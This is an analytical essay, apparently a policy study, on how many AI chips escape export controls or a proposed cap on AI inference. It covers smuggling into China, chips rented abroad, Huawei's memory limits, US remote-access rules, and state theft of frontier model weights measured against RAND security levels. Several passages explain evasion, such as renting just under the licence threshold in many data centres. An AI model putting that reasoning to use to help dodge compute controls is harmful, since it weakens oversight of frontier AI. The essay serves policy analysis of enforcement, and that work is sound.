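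In a smaller case, Alan Hao Hsu, a Texan businessman, admitted in 2025 that he had used his company, Hao Global, to smuggle at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, according to TechRadar's *DoJ takes down sophisticated network smuggling $160m worth of AI chips*. The authorities later arrested two more people in the same operation. Epoch AI counts only 1,776 chips from this case, the number it believes reached China according to Hsu's plea deal. At the usual prices, $160 million would buy more than 6,000 chips, so an estimate based on that sum would be several times too high.

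Epoch AI's list from April was also incomplete. It does not name Greg Lui, whose arrest the Department of Justice announced on 1 October 2026, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*. Prosecutors allege that he and others sent more than $300 million worth of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024, and that the Chinese government was among the buyers. Those servers would add about 12,000 H100e, or 4%, to the list's total. The announcement came two years or more after the alleged shipments.

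Smugglers take a modest risk for these sums. In June 2026 a California court sentenced a Chinese citizen to a year and a day in prison for conspiring to export AI chips (Clough 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*). CNAS estimated that three reported smuggling cases had brought in about $140 million in profit, more than twice what the US agency in charge of export controls spends on enforcement in a year. Malaysian customs officers had also seized 72 AI servers in June 2026. If each of the 102 servers from that seizure and the one in October held eight chips, the two seizures totalled about 800 chips, roughly as many as smugglers brought into China each day in 2025 by Epoch AI's median estimate.

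### Where the chips are

A large purchase of chips can be split among many buyers instead of going into one large cluster. According to the indictment, the Super Micro servers passed through a network of brokers, who could resell them in small lots. Tom's Hardware reports that some went to Alibaba, which denies having received them. The *Wall Street Journal* found in 2024 that many sellers handled only dozens of chips a month. One broker told the *New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips from him at a time, and another described a single order for 2,000.

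Journalists have traced some of the hardware to particular data centres. Zhao, Wee and colleagues, in *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang*, identified nearly 400 servers at companies in Inner Mongolia, Shanghai and Anhui province. Most contained H100s or H200s, and 28 contained Blackwell chips. At eight chips per server, that is about 3,200 chips, equivalent to about 3,500 H100s. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) describes a rack of 72 Blackwell chips, found in Shanghai, that its manufacturer had shipped to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. Business Today's *Nvidia's banned H800, H100 and H200 chips found at Shanghai AI facility* adds 22 servers that Aperia, a cloud company in Singapore, had bought from Dell. Aperia denies wrongdoing, and its chief executive has pleaded not guilty to defrauding suppliers.

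These finds amount to less than 1% of Epoch AI's median. They are not a random sample, because they all come from the records of companies that operate data centres, so they show that clusters exist but not how common they are. *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Stephanie Yang, 2026) reports that universities, including some that the United States has blacklisted, have bought chips too. Epoch AI's 660,000 would include even a single server in a university department.

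Some of the chips have probably gone into training leading models. Jing Yang, The Information's Asia bureau chief, said that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 and DeepSeek trained V4 on Blackwell chips, according to NDTV Profit's *Alice Huang Network's Nvidia Chip Imports May Be Just The Tip*. The United States doesn't allow exports of Blackwell chips to China, but the companies could have rented them abroad, so this doesn't prove that they used smuggled ones. Yang also said that DeepSeek employees had introduced investors to companies linked to Alice Huang, describing them as substantial suppliers of Nvidia chips.

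### Repairs and lifespan

Nvidia spokesman John Rizzo said that the company provides no "support or repairs for restricted products", as Maruccia reports in *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*. He also argued that building a data centre from smuggled parts is very difficult, but the servers that journalists found in Chinese data centres weaken that claim. Most of the H100 and H200 servers in the *New York Times* investigation had warranties that began between March 2024 and August 2025, according to the website of their manufacturer, Gigabyte, though this does not show that anyone would repair them in Inner Mongolia.

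Owners can still take parts from broken servers or pay independent technicians. If they did neither and 10% of the chips failed every year, 66% would still work after four years. With a parallelisation exponent (λ) of 0.5, each step of a project's research on those chips would then take about 23% longer. Even if 25% failed every year, each step would take less than twice as long after four years. The loss could be greater in practice, because one broken chip may leave the other seven in its server unused until someone replaces it. But a refusal to repair chips would take many years to shrink the pool to a harmless size.

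Growth in computing power elsewhere reduces the smuggled chips' share of the world total faster than breakdowns do. If the world's stock reaches 50 to 65 million H100e by the end of 2026, the 660,000 H100e of smuggled chips would fall from 3.3% of it to a little over 1%, unless smugglers brought in more.

It is uncertain whether smuggling has slowed. Jing Yang said that investigations had made it considerably harder since 2024 and that few suppliers could still get Blackwell chips. The United States tightened its licensing rules for South-East Asia on 19 November 2026, and Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to pause shipments of AI servers to four countries there. Nvidia also plans to make overseas buyers run software that tracks where its chips are, but this won't help find chips smuggled earlier. Since December 2025 Washington has also allowed sales of the H200 to China,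 which reduces the incentive to smuggle it. However, Epoch AI's median estimates imply that the stock of smuggled chips roughly quadrupled during 2025, and the finds of November 2026 suggest that its estimate for that period was, if anything, too low.

### Who could find them

Smuggled chips are missing from American records, but they aren't necessarily hidden in China. Selling them there is legal, and their owners use them much like other business equipment. The *New York Times* found 400 servers in filings with China's central bank, because the owners had pledged them as collateral for loans. The filings listed serial numbers, which the reporters compared with records on the manufacturers' websites.

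If China joined an agreement, its government could do the same search with far better access. It could read every loan filing, demand equipment lists from data centres and compare them with electricity use. It could also order all owners of AI chips to register them. It would probably find the big clusters within months. Single servers in universities and small companies would take longer to find, but they matter less.

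Owners would become less open if registration meant losing the use of their chips. Maruccia reports that the Chinese authorities have already told domestic technology companies to stop using foreign AI chips, which gives some of them a reason to keep quiet about theirs now. Brokers who have learned to hide shipments from the Americans could presumably also hide them from Chinese inspectors. Still, hiding chips from Beijing is much harder than hiding a shipment from a foreign customs office, because the owner has to run the machines in China, with Chinese power and staff.

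Other members of the agreement would have to take Beijing's word for much of this. They could check China's declaration against records of legal imports and domestic production, but those records would omit smuggled chips, about a third of the total by the median estimate. If smugglers had brought in 1.6 million H100e and the government declared only 290,000 of them, the declaration would still fall within Epoch AI's 90% interval. The undeclared 1.3 million H100e would be about three quarters of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

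Serial numbers could narrow this gap. Nvidia and the companies that build its servers know which machines they sold and to whom, which is how Gigabyte traced the Shanghai rack to its Malaysian buyer. If inspectors visited every large buyer in South-East Asia and listed the missing machines, they would have a fairly good count of the chips that had gone elsewhere, but they would not know where. They would have to check that each machine was real, because the Super Micro case involved dummy servers. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, found signs of diversion in just six months of government records and thinks its findings "almost certainly understate" the true volume. A systematic count would probably find more than the press has.

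### How fast research could go

The table compares the smuggled chips with OpenAI's 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025. As before, the comparison assumes that both projects have the same software and the same split between agents and experiments.

| Smuggled chips in one project | Share of OpenAI's compute | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 400 servers found by the *New York Times*, 3,500 H100e | 0.2% | 6.4 times as long | 22 times | 490 times |
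| A tenth of the median, 66,000 H100e | 4% | 2.7 times | 5.1 times | 26 times |
| All of the low estimate, 290,000 H100e | 17% | 1.7 times | 2.4 times | 5.9 times |
| All of the median, 660,000 H100e | 39% | 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| All of the high estimate, 1.6 million H100e | 94% | About the same | About the same | 1.1 times |

The last three rows apply only if someone gathers every smuggled chip into one project, which only the Chinese government could plausibly do. It would have to take the chips from the companies that now use them, and they would still be spread over many data centres, which would hamper training more than running agents. Based on the estimates for open-weight models, the median pool could run about 360,000 copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro at once.

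Without the government's help, the size of the largest private holding matters more than the total. A tenth of the median is an arbitrary size for that holding, though it is well below the 141,000 H100e in the Super Micro case. At λ = 0.5, its owner would do research about a fifth as fast as OpenAI. If a cap cut OpenAI to a tenth of its computing power, the owner would take only about 1.6 times as long as OpenAI on each step. A project with the whole median pool would be almost twice as fast as OpenAI under the cap.

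## Countries outside an agreement, and the chips they rent abroad

A country outside an agreement has no duty to limit what its data centres run, and no need to hide them. Smuggled chips make up perhaps a third of the AI computing power in China, and the rest got there legally, from American sellers or Chinese factories. How much computing power a coalition leaves out depends on which countries join and on whether chips are counted by owner, location or user, which may be in three different countries.

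### Counting by owner and by location

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) counts chips by the company that owns them. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power, while Google alone owned about 25%. Epoch AI's import data, which count chips by the country where they ended up, put China's share of the computing power shipped since 2022 at about 10% and the United States' share at 72%.

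The count by owner leaves out smuggled chips, and Huawei is the only Chinese designer it covers. It also doesn't show where chips are located. Chips in an American company's data centre in Malaysia add to the American share by owner and to the Malaysian share by location, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that the largest American cloud companies often build abroad. Neither count shows who uses a chip. Epoch AI counts rented chips under the cloud company that owns them, whether Anthropic rents them or a Chinese company rents them in Singapore.

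*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimates the total computing power that Chinese companies can use, including rented chips. Its median estimate is 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% interval from 1.8 to 4.8 million. The table compares each part of this total with the 20 million H100e that chip companies had sold by the end of 2025.

| Source of computing power | H100e | Running total | Share of 20 million |
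|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and AMD chips bought legally | 460,000 | 460,000 | 2% |
| Huawei chips | 700,000 | 1.16 million | 6% |
| Chips from nine other Chinese designers | 200,000 | 1.37 million | 7% |
| Smuggled chips | 450,000 | 1.82 million | 9% |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 2.84 million | 14% |

The second row is close to Epoch AI's count by owner, and the fourth is close to its count by location. The fourth row would be 10% with Epoch AI's higher median for smuggling. So the 5% and the 10% are compatible, but the relevant figure for a cap on users is a third one, about 14%.

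*Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a chart by the Japanese bank MUFG, gives China 15% of AI computing power, the United States 75%, the European Union less than 5% and everyone else 5%. It cites Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve. The Federal Reserve (2026) used Epoch AI's data on large computing clusters and treats the Chinese figures as a lower bound, because it could include only verified systems. MUFG's 15% therefore probably measures large clusters, and may match the last row of the table only by coincidence.

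H100 equivalents (H100e) also understate China's inference capacity. The H20, Nvidia's weaker chip for China, has about 15% of the H200's arithmetic speed but very fast memory. ChinaTalk counts the 1.5 million H20s that Chinese companies bought as 224,000 H100e, although it says an H20 is arguably better than an H100 at serving a model. If each H20 counted as one H100, the chips inside China would come to about 3.1 million H100e instead of 1.8 million. The world total would rise too, because other chips would also need new conversion rates.

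### A check from the demand side

A day later ChinaTalk published a second estimate, by a different writer, based on the work Chinese AI systems do rather than on chip sales. He estimated that all inference in China, from chatbots to video surveillance, would keep 237,000 H100e busy around the clock. Inference chips are busy perhaps 55% of the time, so this takes about 431,000 of them. For training, he took the chip-hours DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model, added 50% for likely under-reporting, and scaled up to 298 million H100e-hours a year for all Chinese developers. If training clusters run four months a year at 80% of capacity, they need 128,000 H100e. The two parts add up to about 558,000. He then assumed that only 20% of the chips China has acquired are in use at any moment, which implies a total of 2.8 million.

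The two writers did not compare numbers until both had finished, and ChinaTalk takes the match as a sign that they are on the right track. The match is weak evidence, because the second method gives 5.6 million if 10% of the chips are at work and 1.9 million if 30% are. The last step also seems to count idle time twice, because the 558,000 already includes chips that sit idle between requests and between training runs. The work alone would keep about 271,000 H100e busy all year, and dividing that by 20% gives only 1.4 million.

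The estimate probably also errs in the other direction. It sets aside about 50 million H100e-hours for research beyond the production runs, about a sixth of all training compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent only about 10% of its research and development compute on final training runs. If Chinese companies experiment anywhere near as much, they need far more chips for research than the article allows.

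A reader of the first article cited a speech in which a Chinese official put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops (a petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations per second) at the end of 2025. If the official was counting 16-bit operations, as Chinese statistics usually do, that equals about 1.6 million H100s. This is close to ChinaTalk's figure of 1.8 million for the chips inside China, although an official count might well omit smuggled ones.

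### What four coalitions leave out

A coalition's law applies most easily to chips on its members' territory, so the calculation starts with where chips are located. Epoch AI's figures put 18% of the world's computing power outside the United States and China, but few published sources break that share down further. The table assumes that American allies (the European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia) hold 9% of the world total, the Gulf states and South-East Asia 7%, and all other countries 2%. It applies these shares to the same 20 million H100e.

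The table also counts chips that Chinese companies rent inside the coalition. ChinaTalk finds that the largest share of rented chips is in South-East Asia but gives no breakdown, so the table uses an assumed split of 600,000 H100e there, 200,000 in the United States and 200,000 in allied countries.

| Coalition | Chips outside it | Chips inside it, rented to Chinese companies | Total out of reach |
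|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 5.6 million (28%) | 0.2 million | 5.8 million (29%) |
| United States and allies | 3.8 million (19%) | 0.4 million | 4.2 million (21%) |
| These plus the Gulf and South-East Asia | 2.4 million (12%) | 1.0 million | 3.4 million (17%) |
| These plus China | 0.4 million (2%) | None | 0.4 million (2%) |

The assumed split of chips between the allies on one side and the Gulf and South-East Asia on the other affects only the second row. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes the roles of Britain, Germany and Japan as marginal, which suggests a small allied share. South-East Asia may hold more than the table assumes. Notebookcheck reports that Malaysia imported $5.3 billion of graphics processors in one quarter of 2025, about 13% of Nvidia's sales, though some presumably went on to China. Moving five percentage points from the allies to the Gulf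 and South-East Asia would raise the share of chips outside the second coalition from 19% to 24%.

If the Gulf and South-East Asia joined, the coalition's territory would gain 1.4 million H100e, but the total out of reach would fall by only 0.8 million because Chinese companies rent many of those chips. To get the full benefit, the coalition would also have to control who rents them. China would make much more difference than any other new member. Once it joined, its smuggled chips, 660,000 H100e by Epoch AI's median estimate, would be a bigger gap than the chips in all the countries still outside.

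The first row may overstate the gap, because the United States can also regulate American companies' data centres abroad. Five American companies own about 71% of the world's AI computing power, and SpaceXAI uses about another 3%, most of which it owns. A rule covering American companies, wherever their chips are, would miss at most about 26% of the world total. A rule covering both American territory and American companies would miss less than a rule covering only one, but no published data show how much less.

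If a cap slowed research in the United States, developers would also have a reason to rent or build in countries without one, and those countries' share of the world's AI chips would grow. The United States and its allies can limit this by refusing to export chips to such countries, since American companies design most of the world's AI chips. The world's stock tripled in 2025, and at that pace the share held by a country that received no new chips would fall by about two thirds in a year.

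### Huawei and its shortage of memory

China can avoid that only by using its own chips, most of which Huawei makes. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The 2026 chips will be equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 4% of the 23 million H100 equivalents that Nvidia will ship. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, runs 8-bit calculations at about half the speed of the H100, which Nvidia began selling in 2022.

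The main constraint on the number of chips is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit next to the processor and feed it data. Chinese companies bought more than 10 million foreign stacks before American export controls on HBM took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the last of this stockpile in 2026. It breaks down the 1.5 million chips by their memory:

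- About 750,000 have slower memory of a different kind. They suit prefill, the reading of a model's input.
- Another 430,000 use what is left of the stockpile, along with HBM that smugglers brought in during 2025.
- About 240,000 use Chinese HBM, mostly from a company called CXMT.
- The remaining 80,000 use newly smuggled HBM.

With only Chinese HBM, Huawei's output would reach about 1 million H100e a year by 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much foreign HBM in 2028 as Chinese factories could supply, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it would still make only 11% as much computing power as Nvidia. Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible. In its optimistic case, Chinese memory production grows 18-fold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030. Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, well below what Nvidia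 will probably produce in 2028.

Huawei does better when output is measured by memory speed, going from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028. Software is a weakness, though. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei chips, failed to complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. But DeepSeek does serve V4.1 Flash to customers on Huawei chips, and running automated researchers requires the same kind of work from a chip. A shortage of good training chips would therefore hold China back less under a cap on inference than in a race to train the largest model.

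### The H200 exports

China's other legal source is Nvidia. In December 2025 the US government agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, which is now two generations behind Nvidia's newest chips. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), officials review each application, and shipments to China may not exceed half the number that go to American customers. An American laboratory must test the chips, and a 25% tariff applies when they pass through the United States. IFP, a think tank in Washington, adds that officials must refuse any export that would take chips away from American buyers.

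By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) takes this figure from licensing records released by a congressional committee, and notes that none of the chips had shipped by then. If they were all H200s, they would have added the equivalent of 880,000 H100s to China's supply, as much as Huawei's whole output for 2026.

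Most of the H200s meant for China have still not arrived, partly because Beijing wants its companies to buy Chinese chips and has restricted imports. Financial Express, citing Reuters, reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, and that several large internet companies had each received about 10,000. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales to China of the H200 and other licensed chips of its generation in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At the smugglers' prices that Epoch AI collected, that amount would buy 100,000 to 130,000 H200s. The chips in Hong Kong would cost more than $10 billion at those prices, so most of them can't be part of that quarter's sales.

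On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped these shipments. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* reports that the company gave no reason. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, pointed out that China had already been refusing most deliveries. If Beijing let in the 600,000 chips, computing power inside China would be about a third higher than at the end of 2025. Beijing could make that decision in a few days, whereas Huawei needs most of a year to produce that much computing power.

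### Where the shares are heading

These figures allow a rough projection for China. The world's stock should reach 50 to 65 million H100e by the end of 2026. China would add about 880,000 H100e that year from Huawei, perhaps 200,000 from other Chinese designers and 100,000 from licensed H200s. Smuggled chips would add another 480,000 if smuggling continues at its 2025 pace. For 2028, the projection uses Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's output with only Chinese memory and of Nvidia's output, which approaches 100 million H100e that year. It assumes Nvidia produces 50 million in 2027. It leaves out new chips from Google, Amazon and AMD, so its world total is probably too low.

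| | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World stock | 20 million | 50–65 million | At least 200 million |
| Chips in China | 1.8 million | 3.5 million | 6.4 million |
| China's share by location | 9% | 5–7% | About 3% |
| The same plus rented chips, if they stay at 5% of the world's stock | 14% | 10–12% | About 8% |

If Beijing let in the H200s from Hong Kong in time, China's share by location would be 6 to 8% at the end of 2026. A change in American policy on newer chips would matter more, and Congress is trying to prevent one. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that a bill called the AI Overwatch Act would block exports to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and any others as good for at least 18 months. Lau and colleagues describe a version that would make the ban permanent.

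ChinaTalk's second article projects demand instead. If Chinese inference grew fivefold in 2026, about as fast as token use worldwide, China would need 11 million H100e at the same 20% utilization. The projection above puts its supply at about 6 million, including rented chips, so its companies would have to raise utilization or leave some demand unmet. DeepSeek's limits on free users in November suggest both are happening.

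If China's share shrinks while the American share by location stays at 72%, all other countries together will go from 18% of the world's stock of chips in 2025 to about 25% in 2028. The new American licence requirements for South-East Asia may hold the region back, but they exempt companies headquartered in the United States, which can go on building data centres there. Epoch AI warned in April 2026 that the war in Iran could slow data centre construction in the Gulf. If the United States acted alone, it would leave out a similar percentage of chips in 2028 as today, but more of them would be in countries that buy from American companies and may be open to persuasion.

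### Chips inside the coalition, users outside

National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) traces the growth of renting chips abroad to a US export rule from October 2023. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control agency, banned shipments of advanced chips to any country if they were "for an entity" with headquarters in China. The rule did not expressly cover a data centre that kept the chips and sold computing time on them. Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could apparently still rent them, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest chip importers.

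ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent 1.03 million H100e of chips abroad, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. The writer listed clusters that Chinese companies had built or reserved abroad and gave each a range of sizes. The largest unknown is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that the American company Oracle runs for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. He added smaller ranges for American, European and other Asian data centres, partly from tender documents, and then multiplied the total by a factor to account for undiscovered rentals.

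That factor is a guess he could not test, because only the cloud companies know who their customers are. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American ones what share of their computing power serves Chinese companies, and none would answer. Even a full list of customers would leave some doubt, since a customer may be a reseller or a subsidiary with an address in Singapore. Some chips might also appear in two estimates, because an outsider who can't find a chip that Megaspeed imported doesn't know whether somebody moved it to China or rented it out.

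The computing capacity that outsiders rent can change much faster than a count of chips suggests, because a server can switch customers without being moved. A server that runs a bank's chatbot this month can run a Chinese company's research agents next month. Outsiders could therefore rent far more capacity than they do now.

The Vanguard USA reports that the investment bank Jefferies expected new American limits on renting to cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 to $62 billion in the following year. Epoch AI puts the price of Nvidia's B300 at about $40,000, or roughly $17,000 per H100e, so the lost sales would equal about 3 million H100e. That is three times ChinaTalk's median for the whole stock of rented chips at the end of 2025. The comparison is loose, because some of the revenue comes from networking equipment and the new limits also affect buyers with no Chinese customers. Nvidia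 expected no effect on its total revenue, since other customers were waiting for the same chips.

Distance seems to hardly matter when Chinese companies use rented chips abroad for large training runs. The heavy traffic of a training run stays inside the data centre, and the developer in Beijing only sends instructions and reads results. ChinaTalk doubts that such runs are possible because signals take too long to travel, but a reader disputed this. Chinese rules on sending users' data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle for companies that want to train on such data. An automated researcher sends little text and needs no user data, so it can run just as well in Johor as in Beijing.

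If one project could use every rented chip in ChinaTalk's median estimate, it would have 60% of the computing power that OpenAI had at the end of 2025. A Chinese company with a tenth of those chips would have 6%. With λ = 0.5 and equally good software, each step of its research would take about four times as long as OpenAI's. The company would also have chips in China, which this calculation leaves out. The comparison with capped American companies applies to a regime that binds only those companies.

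A ceiling on the total inference in each data centre would cover its chips no matter who rents them. Other caps bind only developers, so a coalition that chose one would depend on cloud companies to identify customers from outside the coalition who rent bare servers and run an open-weight model on them.

### American law on remote access

For nearly twenty years, American cloud companies worked on the understanding that selling computing power is not an export. The Remote Access Security Act would give the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) authority over remote access, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. The Senate has its own bipartisan version, but it had not become law by early December.

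An interim rule of November 2026 from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that gives a company from a listed country access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance. American export rules use this measure for computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 H100s and counts 22 listed countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these countries.

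National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes how the rule reaches chips already abroad. If a data centre starts renting them to a Chinese company above the limit, its operator needs a licence from BIS. Sellers must keep records of how the data centre checks its customers, including who owns them, and must treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. Operators that already had such customers got 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

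This is the closest thing the United States has to a customer-identification rule for cloud companies. The Biden administration proposed a broader one in January 2024, and ChinaTalk wants the government to put it into effect. The new rule works through licences to export and transfer chips, so it fits foreign data centres better than American ones, where Chinese companies may also rent chips.

The legal basis for the US restriction on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies is uncertain. BIS now maintains that such rentals have been illegal since 2023, but it had earlier advised that a company that only provides computing capacity is outside the export regulations. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the agency had also lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. An operator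 that loses its main customer could cite both the advice and the lobbying in court.

Congress may settle the question. Eastland reported on 4 December that congressional leaders had agreed to add three chip bills to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. The AI Overwatch Act would limit remote access. The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to carry a mechanism that tracks their location or inventory. This would help a regulator find the chips but not identify who is using them.

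Even a legally sound rule would let through a good deal of automated research. The threshold suits the large clusters that train frontier models. A company renting 750 H100e, just under the limit, would have much less computing power than that, but could run about 400 copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Each step of research would take it almost 50 times as long as OpenAI, at λ = 0.5. If it rented the same amount from each of 100 data centres, it would have 75,000 H100e and take less than five times as long. The rule does add up "linked" data centres that share a workload, but separate agents hardly need to communicate, and each operator would see only a small customer.

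Commercial recommender systems, which choose what people see in shops and on social media, need no licence. ByteDance runs some of the largest in the world, and an operator would have to monitor the chips' activity to know whether they had switched from ranking videos to writing code. The country list is also much shorter than the list of countries that would be outside an inference cap. A developer that moved its headquarters to a country outside both the list and the coalition could rent as many chips as it could afford.

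## Stolen frontier models in state data centres

A company that rents chips beyond a coalition's reach can run the best open-weight model but not the newest closed ones, because their developers keep the weights private. A government could steal those weights and run the models in its own data centres. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that the best Chinese models score about as well on dozens of tests as American models did six and a half months earlier, a gap that a successful theft would close at once.

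The gap may be wider for the models that matter most for a cap. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on security at AI companies, the most capable and dangerous models are probably ones that companies use only internally, including models built for AI research and versions without safeguards. A company might use an automated researcher for months before selling access to it, or never sell access at all.

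When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, everyone could see what the model could do, and most people who downloaded it had few chips. A government that steals a model can keep quiet about it, so regulators elsewhere may not know that they have lost control of the model. It may also own thousands of chips or be able to take them from companies at home. But to keep the theft secret, it can't rent chips abroad, since it would have to put the stolen weights on machines that a foreign company operates.

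### A tenth or half of China's declared chips

According to a Chinese official, the country's AI computing power at the end of 2025 was equivalent to about 1.6 million H100s. Suppose a government with this much computing power steals a model able to automate AI research. If it uses 10% of that power to run the model, it has 160,000 H100e, enough for about 87,000 copies at once by the estimate used earlier for Kimi K3.1 Pro. If it uses 50%, it has 800,000 H100e, enough for about 430,000 copies. A closed frontier model could need far more or far less computing power per copy than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

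The table compares both projects with OpenAI's 1.7 million H100e. OpenAI uses about half of its computing power to serve customers, and a secret project would have no customers, so the table also compares both projects with the half that OpenAI uses for research.

| State project | Compared with | Share | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160,000 H100e | All of OpenAI's chips | 9% | 2.0 times as long | 3.3 times | 11 times |
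| 160,000 H100e | OpenAI's research chips | 19% | 1.7 times | 2.3 times | 5.3 times |
| 800,000 H100e | All of OpenAI's chips | 47% | 1.3 times | 1.5 times | 2.1 times |
| 800,000 H100e | OpenAI's research chips | 94% | About the same | About the same | 1.1 times |

Forethought assumes that λ = 0.6 and that a fully automated company would take 11 days to double its software for the first time. On those assumptions, and with the shares measured against all of OpenAI's chips, the first doubling would take the smaller project about six and a half weeks and the larger one about two and a half weeks. Software doubled about every three months when humans did the research, so even the smaller project would progress about twice as fast as the whole frontier did then.

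The smaller project would be fairly easy to supply. Huawei should make the equivalent of 880,000 H100s in 2026, so about ten weeks of its output would equip the project, and the government would not need to take chips from anyone. Diverting half of the country's chips would be much more conspicuous. DeepSeek, for example, is already short of chips and could hardly lose half of them without its customers noticing.

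These figures assume that the state's software is as good as OpenAI's in every respect. The stolen weights supply the automated researchers, but not the code, data and methods that OpenAI uses to train new models.

### RAND's security levels

Most discussion of the problem uses a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024). RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from governments, the security industry and frontier AI companies. They sorted attackers into five categories by resources and skill, and defined a security level (SL) to match each one.

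| Level | Attackers that a system at this level can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate or untargeted effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking organisations, in most of their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable of these organisations, in most of their top-priority operations |

The categories mark points on a continuum, and even SL5 requires only a plausible claim to be able to stop such operations. RAND concentrated on weights because they combine everything that went into training. It cites estimates that training cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights needs only the model's design and enough chips to run it.

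METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the security of model weights among the elements common to twelve developers' policies. Google DeepMind's policy uses RAND's scale directly. According to AI Lab Watch, a newsletter that follows AI companies' safety practices, the policy recommends about SL3 for models slightly short of automating AI research and about SL4 once AI can do that research with essentially no human involvement. The newsletter objects that the policy contains no details and no way to hold the company to it, and that Google DeepMind repeatedly calls these levels recommendations.

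On Anthropic's own scale, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) includes measures to protect weights against non-state attackers. The company put these measures in place in 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its policy at the time also covered state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques, but not a government trying to steal a particular model.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier developers at roughly SL3, below what they would need to defend against a state. It finds that some of Anthropic's measures come closer to SL4, such as letting only approved programs run, but that the company limits outgoing data through the network, while SL4 requires limits in the hardware. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic acknowledges that it must "quickly and dramatically improve" its preparedness, and lists security first.

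Outsiders can check little of this. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), even the best third-party assessments lack independent auditors who draw extensively on non-public information, which is standard practice in older industries. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack genuinely independent audits. The SL3 estimate is therefore an informed guess, and a company's real level could be higher or lower.

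It is also doubtful that SL4 would be enough. *The Checklist*, an essay on what AI safety will require, expected that early versions of transformative AI would need protection against "all but the most sophisticated nation-state-level attacks". A commenter objected that this leaves out attacks a government treats as a top priority, even though the essay expects the weights to be among the world's most sought-after resources. The objection is strong, because any government that understood what an automated researcher could do would probably make stealing it a top priority, and only SL5 is meant for that case.

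SL5 is still mostly a plan. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in 2026, is a first attempt to write down its requirements. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, the lead researcher on RAND's report, proposes a national programme to reach SL5.

### Known thefts and lapses

The public knows of few thefts of model weights, as Alexandra Alper of Reuters reports in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*. RAND counted one permanent leak of a model that ranked among the best of its day, and possibly a second. It cites a Meta model in March 2023 and a model by the French company Mistral in January 2024. Both models spread online, so the result was much like an open release.

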